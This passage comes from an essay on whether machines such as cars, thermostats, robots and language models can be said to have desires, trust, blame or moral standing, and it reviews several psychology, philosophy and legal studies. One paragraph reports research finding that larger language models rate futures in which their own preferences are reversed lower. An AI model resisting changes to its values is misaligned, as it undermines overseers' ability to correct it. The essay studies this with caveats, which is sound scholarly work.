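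This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the choice has a consequence. But every choice the car makes has consequences too, and it sometimes gives up comfort to save fuel. Doing a long task is a sacrifice for the model only if it has some reason to avoid the task. Researchers could first establish that a model reliably chooses short tasks over long ones, and then test whether it will choose a long one to avoid deceiving somebody. If it did, they would know that honesty has a weight in its choices, as comfort does in the car's, but not yet whether honesty is anything more than a weight.

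A gap between a model's words and actions does not show that it has values it fails to live up to. A driver who condemns speeding but speeds at night has such a gap, but it also troubles her. Without something comparable, the model may simply have two habits that different prompts trigger.

The car easily passes the test of inner causes, since an engineer can change the stored value of b and watch the car choose differently. The evidence is weaker for the utilities of language models. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes that could predict a model's utilities from its inner activity, and the predictions were better for larger models. But a probe can find information that plays no part in the model's choices, which is why Li and colleagues also altered what Othello-GPT represented. If researchers similarly altered a utility and the model's choices changed to match in many different tasks,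 they would have found the model's counterpart to b. Although this counterpart would affect more kinds of task than b does, it would still be a weight.

One of Mazeika and colleagues' tests goes beyond weights by including changes to the model's own preferences. For pairs of outcomes that a model had already ranked, they added to the list a future in which it ranked them the other way round. Larger models tended to rate such a future lower, especially if it reversed a strong preference. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist having their values changed. The test can't be applied to the car, because none of the car's options involves its own formula.

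Even so, models may have picked up their dislike of changes to their preferences from human writing, where it is common. Disliking any such change is also different from valuing something. The driver who cares about the speed limit would gladly stop caring if the limit proved to be a clerical error. A better test would give a model good evidence that one of its strong preferences rests on a mistake, then check whether it rated reversing that preference higher than before.

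## Trust, blame and moral standing

People usually decide how to treat a machine without such tests. Someone who thinks of her car as an agent may trust it to drive, blame it for a crash or feel sorry to scrap it. Psychologists have found that these reactions are easy to influence. It is less clear whether an as-if attribution justifies them.

### A car named Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley describe an experiment in which they randomly assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to three groups. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features. The third had the same self-driving car, but with a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice that gave much the same explanations.

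After about six minutes, participants rated the car's mental abilities and how much they trusted it. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The crash was almost unavoidable by design and clearly the other driver's fault. The researchers measured each participant's heart rate, and 42 students watched videos of the participants and rated how startled they looked. The researchers took a calmer reaction as a sign of trust. Finally, participants answered questions about who was responsible and who should be punished.

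| Measure | Ordinary car | Unnamed self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental abilities (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust, from answers to questions | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Trust, from heart rate and startle | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

(In the last three rows, 0 is roughly the average for all participants.)

People credited Iris with more mental ability than the unnamed car and stayed calmer during the crash. Their reported trust in the two self-driving cars did not differ significantly, but they blamed Iris less. Waytz and colleagues explain that a driver who seems competent also seems less responsible when hit by someone else. They expect that people would give Iris more credit for avoiding the crash, but they did not test this.

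Part of the increase in trust was reasonable, because people who learned that a car could steer itself had learned something about what it could do. But the car named Iris drove exactly as the unnamed one did, so its name and voice were no evidence that it would drive better.

The measures are also less clear than their labels suggest. The questions about mental abilities asked how smart the car was, and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. A participant could give a self-driving car high marks for all of these without thinking that it had a mind. The blame score combined six answers, and four of them were about the designers, the engineer or the company. A high score may therefore mean that people blamed the car's makers more than the car. (General Motors paid for part of the research.)

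Waytz and colleagues focus on trust in someone's competence, which they distinguish from trust in their predictability, integrity or benevolence. An as-if attribution can justify trust in a machine's competence if it has predicted the machine's behaviour well in similar conditions, though a good record on empty roads is weak evidence of how the machine will behave in heavy traffic. The attribution doesn't justify trust in the machine's benevolence. The cars that left room for cyclists only to save their company money were competent and, for years, predictable. A cyclist who thought they cared about her would have had no warning of what they would do when the law changed.

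### Cars with personalities

Thinking of a car as having a personality can also make its owner less willing to replace it. Chandler and Schwarz (2010), in *Use does not wear ragged the fabric of friendship*, asked 92 students how likely they were to replace their cars before they left college, on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had first rated their car's personality, such as how quarrelsome or sympathetic it was, gave an average answer of 2.23. The average was 3.14 among those who had first rated mechanical qualities such as reliability, and 3.15 among those who had rated nothing.

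The personality questions also seemed to change what the students considered. Among students who had rated mechanical qualities, those who described their cars more favourably were less inclined to replace them (a correlation of −0.50). Among those who had answered the personality questions, the correlation was only −0.15, which could easily be chance. Chandler and Schwarz compare this with friendship, since people don't usually abandon their friends for becoming old and irritable.

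In a second study, 127 students first found their car's colour on a chart, which gave it either a warm name, such as "summer blue", or a cold one, such as "blizzard blue". Among students who then rated their car's personality, the average likelihood of replacing it was 2.23 if the name was warm and 3.48 if it was cold. This difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The name had no reliable effect on the other students.

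Both studies measured what students said they would do and did not check whether they kept their cars. Five questions about personality made the students less willing to part with their cars, although the cars had not changed. The students did not have to believe that their cars were alive for this to happen, and Chandler and Schwarz accept that most people know cars are inanimate. An owner's reluctance to scrap her car is therefore no evidence that the car has anything to lose. Her fondness for it may still be a good reason to keep it, as it might be with an old sweater, but she needs a different reason to think that scrapping the car would wrong it.

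### Choosing a description of a robot

Neither experiment shows whether people explain a machine's behaviour by its beliefs and desires. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, designed a questionnaire to find out. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. In one, iCub is playing cards and leans towards its opponent's hand while he looks away. Participants moved a slider towards the description they found more plausible, either that iCub was trying to cheat or that it had lost its balance for a moment.

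The average score was 40.73 on a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental). Averages for individual stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, so the scores depended heavily on what the robot was doing. Of the 89 people who knew nothing about robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical descriptions overall and 27 towards mental ones.

Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance towards robots, partly because the average score was well above 0. This is weak evidence, since someone who had no opinion and left every slider in the middle would have scored 50. The range across stories is better evidence. The researchers say that people may only be treating iCub as if it had a mind, without believing that it has one.

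Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, objects that questionnaires like this one measure only half of the intentional stance. They test whether people attribute beliefs and desires to a machine, but not whether people expect it to act rationally on them. Datteri argues that people can do either without the other.

In his example, two observers think a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes that its docking station is in the kitchen. The first assumes that it will do whatever is most rational, given that desire and belief. The second assumes only that whenever it wants to recharge, it turns towards the room where it believes the station is. Both expect it to head for the kitchen. But if the kitchen door is shut and the robot could get in through the dining room, only the first observer has a reason to expect it to go round. Both would choose the mental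 description on the questionnaire, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

People can also treat something as rational without attributing a mind to it. Datteri cites the psychologist John Anderson, who predicts behaviour by assuming it is the best way to reach some goal in a given environment. On this approach, one can say a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm without saying that it wants to.

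The criticism matters for trust because a pedestrian who thinks an approaching self-driving car wants not to hurt her will cross only if she also expects it to act sensibly on that desire. If she thinks only humans are rational, she may stay on the pavement. Waytz and colleagues came closer to asking about this expectation, since their questions included how well the car could anticipate and plan.

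Datteri may slightly overstate the gap between the two assumptions. Saying that iCub leaned over because it was trying to cheat already assumes that leaning over is a sensible way to see someone's cards. A participant who chooses that description therefore seems to find the robot's action rational on that occasion. Her choice doesn't show what she would expect the robot to do next, and Datteri is mainly concerned with people's expectations. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) presents a later version of the test, but that version also asks people to judge mental and mechanical descriptions of photographs, so the same criticism applies.

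Datteri suggests that a better test might be modelled on a 1995 experiment on one-year-olds by Gergely and colleagues. Some infants watched a ball curve round an obstacle to reach its destination. Others saw it take the same curved path when nothing was in the way. The researchers then removed the obstacle. Infants who had seen the ball avoid it were more surprised when the ball curved again than when it went straight, although the curved path was the one they knew. They seemed to expect the ball to take the most sensible route. Researchers could show adults a robot in the same way and ask what they expect it to do once the obstacle is gone.

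### Moral agents without minds

Someone may expect a car to act rationally without thinking that it can do wrong. When people say that a car was to blame for a crash, they may mean only that it caused the crash, as a worn brake pad might. That claim doesn't require them to treat the car as an agent, even in an as-if sense. But they may also mean that the car did wrong and deserves their anger, which seems to require that it could have understood what it was doing.

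Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose something in between. They separate the question of whether something is a moral agent from the question of whether it is responsible. In their view, a moral agent is anything that can perform actions for good or evil, and it need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. They give three criteria for being an agent:

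- It changes its state in response to a stimulus (interactivity).
- It can change its state without a stimulus (autonomy).
- It can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability).

Whether something meets these criteria depends on what they call the level of abstraction, roughly the set of features that someone has chosen to observe. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect some threshold defined on those features, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold for a self-driving car is to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres. A car that always does so is good, but one that leaves 1.4 metres even once, because mud has covered a sensor, is evil.

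That is an odd use of "evil", but the approach lets people judge what a machine does without first settling whether it has a mind, and judge animals and organisations in the same way. Floridi and Sanders accept that the main drawback is having to count artificial agents as moral agents.

Ordinary cruise control fails the third criterion because it always adds the same amount of throttle for each km/h below the set speed. A self-tuning controller is a harder case because the answer depends on how an engineer describes its rules, as it does with Kenton and colleagues' test. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a similar point against Floridi and Sanders by distinguishing what a user sees from what a designer sees. It argues that if the designer can see that an unmodifiable table controls the device, the device is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.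 By this reasoning, the car that steered by a fixed table is not a moral agent, even if it seemed to know the way to the station.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that artefacts matter morally but are not moral agents. Brey (2014) similarly holds that artefacts can be "moral factors", his term for the parts of a network that have moral implications, without being agents. The seat-belt interlock would be one, since it affects whether people survive a crash. Brey accepts that future robots may be capable of moral deliberation, but expects them to still lack important features of human agents.

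The two sides disagree less about what to do than their terms suggest. If the company's cars start passing cyclists too closely, Floridi and Sanders can say that the cars act wrongly, while Johnson would deny that the cars are agents. Both sides can still hold the company responsible and demand that it change the program. Johnson's wording seems safer, because in ordinary speech a moral agent is someone who can answer for what they have done. Floridi and Sanders remove this implication, but a reader who forgets that may think the cars should take some of the company's blame.

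### Intent without legal status

Courts sometimes have to decide who pays for a crash or whether a contract is binding before philosophers agree about agency. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay argue that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without making the system a legal person. They separate status, which concerns legal personhood and rights, from attribution, which concerns intent, reliance and responsibility.

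The law can attribute intent to a party without finding it in that party's own mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he was joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm. The court held him to it because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Companies have no minds, but courts convict them of crimes by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or by combining what several employees knew. American statutes also allow computer programs to make contracts that nobody reviews, and the decision to use the program supplies the intent. If a firm's purchasing program orders 500 chairs, the firm can't escape the contract merely by pointing out that no employee intended to order them.

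Gervais and Nay conclude that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, not to describe someone's mental state. Courts could therefore treat an AI system's actions as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the people or companies behind it responsible. It doesn't matter here that the system's aims are derived, because the law has never required an intention to be original.

They also tested whether an AI agent behaves in ways that courts treat as signs of purpose. In 50 trials, they asked an agent to build a working web server with a login system, and sabotaged its work with missing components, corrupted settings and other faults. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. When one method failed, it usually tried another, and in some trials it changed programming language.

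A constant goal is weak evidence of an aim by itself, since cruise control also keeps to its set speed. Using a variety of methods to reach the goal is much better evidence, and resembles what Bennett looks for in an animal that can run, climb or swim to get food. But this is evidence only of an aim, and Gervais and Nay say their argument does not depend on AI systems having consciousness or moral agency.

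This is a good defence of as-if attribution in contract law, which exists partly to protect people who reasonably relied on what others seemed to mean. It is less convincing for serious crimes. Convicting an engineer of intending a death because her program killed someone while pursuing its goal would condemn her for an intention she never had. Charges such as recklessness, which Gervais and Nay also discuss, fit better because they concern the risk she took in deploying the program.

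### The welfare of a thermostat

Responsibility and moral standing are different. Something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. A court can fine a company even though the company has no feelings to hurt. Nobody blames a baby for anything, but it is still wrong to hurt her. So even if a machine is not responsible for what it does, people might still owe it something.

One argument that they do starts from desire:

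1. Anything that has desires can fare well or badly, depending on whether it gets what it wants.
2. Anything that people can usefully describe as having desires has them.
3. People can usefully describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20 °C.
4. So a thermostat can fare well or badly.

If everything that can fare well or badly has moral standing, then thermostats have it too. Suppose a boiler breaks down in January and the room stays at 12 °C for three weeks. The thermostat would be badly off the whole time. The owner could help it by mending the boiler, or satisfy it at once by turning the dial down to 12. Similarly, a considerate driver would lower the set speed on a long climb, because a purely proportional cruise control set to 100 km/h would never reach that speed and so would be badly off too.

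Almost nobody will accept this, so the argument seems to prove too much. It may go wrong in linking desire to welfare. Watson's squash player would probably be no better off for hitting his opponent, so getting what one wants isn't always good for one. The example doesn't show that desires never matter to welfare, and the squash player has plenty of others that do. The thermostat has only one desire, so a defender of the argument would have to explain why satisfying it is good for the thermostat.

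#### A stricter criterion of desire

One way to avoid this conclusion is to reject the second premise and require more than a useful description. Bennett's unity condition, for example, excludes thermostats and cruise control, but it may well admit a chess computer, or the AI agent that changed programming language to get a server running. Few people think that losing harms a chess computer. One could exclude these systems too by requiring that anything with a desire be capable of disappointment, but that is close to requiring consciousness.

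A strict criterion may also exclude too much. Bennett's tentacled sea creature has no desire for food by his standard, but if it can feel pain, it can surely fare badly. Anyone who keeps the strict criterion would have to say that pain can be bad for a creature that wants nothing, and would then need a second account of welfare alongside the one based on desire.

#### A requirement of consciousness

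Another response is to keep the generous criterion of desire but hold that only conscious beings can fare well or badly. On this view, nobody pities a thermostat because a cold room doesn't feel like anything to it, which is probably the most natural explanation. People can still say that thermostats want things.

The requirement doesn't imply that people must feel everything that is bad for them. If a woman's colleagues secretly ruin her reputation, she may be worse off even if she never finds out. But if the harm doesn't depend on what she feels, it isn't obvious why it matters that she can feel anything. One answer is that she cares about her reputation and only a conscious being can care, though a defender of unconscious desires would ask why caring requires consciousness.

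Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine that isn't built like an animal. Even a long record of correctly predicting the machine's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims would not show whether it is conscious. People who think moral standing requires consciousness may therefore neglect a machine that can suffer, or make sacrifices for one that can't.

#### Standing too slight to count

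One can also accept the conclusion but deny that it matters much. Someone who agrees with Dennett that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people might say that welfare comes in degrees too, and that a thermostat has a tiny amount.

The difficulty is that minute amounts add up. Suppose that a thermostat's welfare counts for a millionth of a person's. A warehouse containing ten million thermostats, each with its own small heater, would then count for as much as

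10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 people.

If thermostats have welfare that can be added together, a rescuer who could save either a warehouse holding enough of them or nine people from a fire ought to save the warehouse. A defender of this view could avoid that conclusion by holding that no number of thermostats outweighs a person. But she would still have some duty to turn the dial down for a frustrated thermostat whenever she could do so without any sacrifice. She could instead say that welfare below a certain level doesn't count, but she would need a reason for drawing the line there.

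She would also have to explain why the thermostat has so little welfare. Lack of persistence can't be the reason, since the thermostat will signal for heat all winter. If the reason is that it has only one simple desire, then a machine with thousands of complicated aims might have a great deal of welfare, even if it feels nothing. If the reason is that the thermostat feels nothing, it is hard to see why its welfare should count at all, and she might as well have required consciousness from the start.
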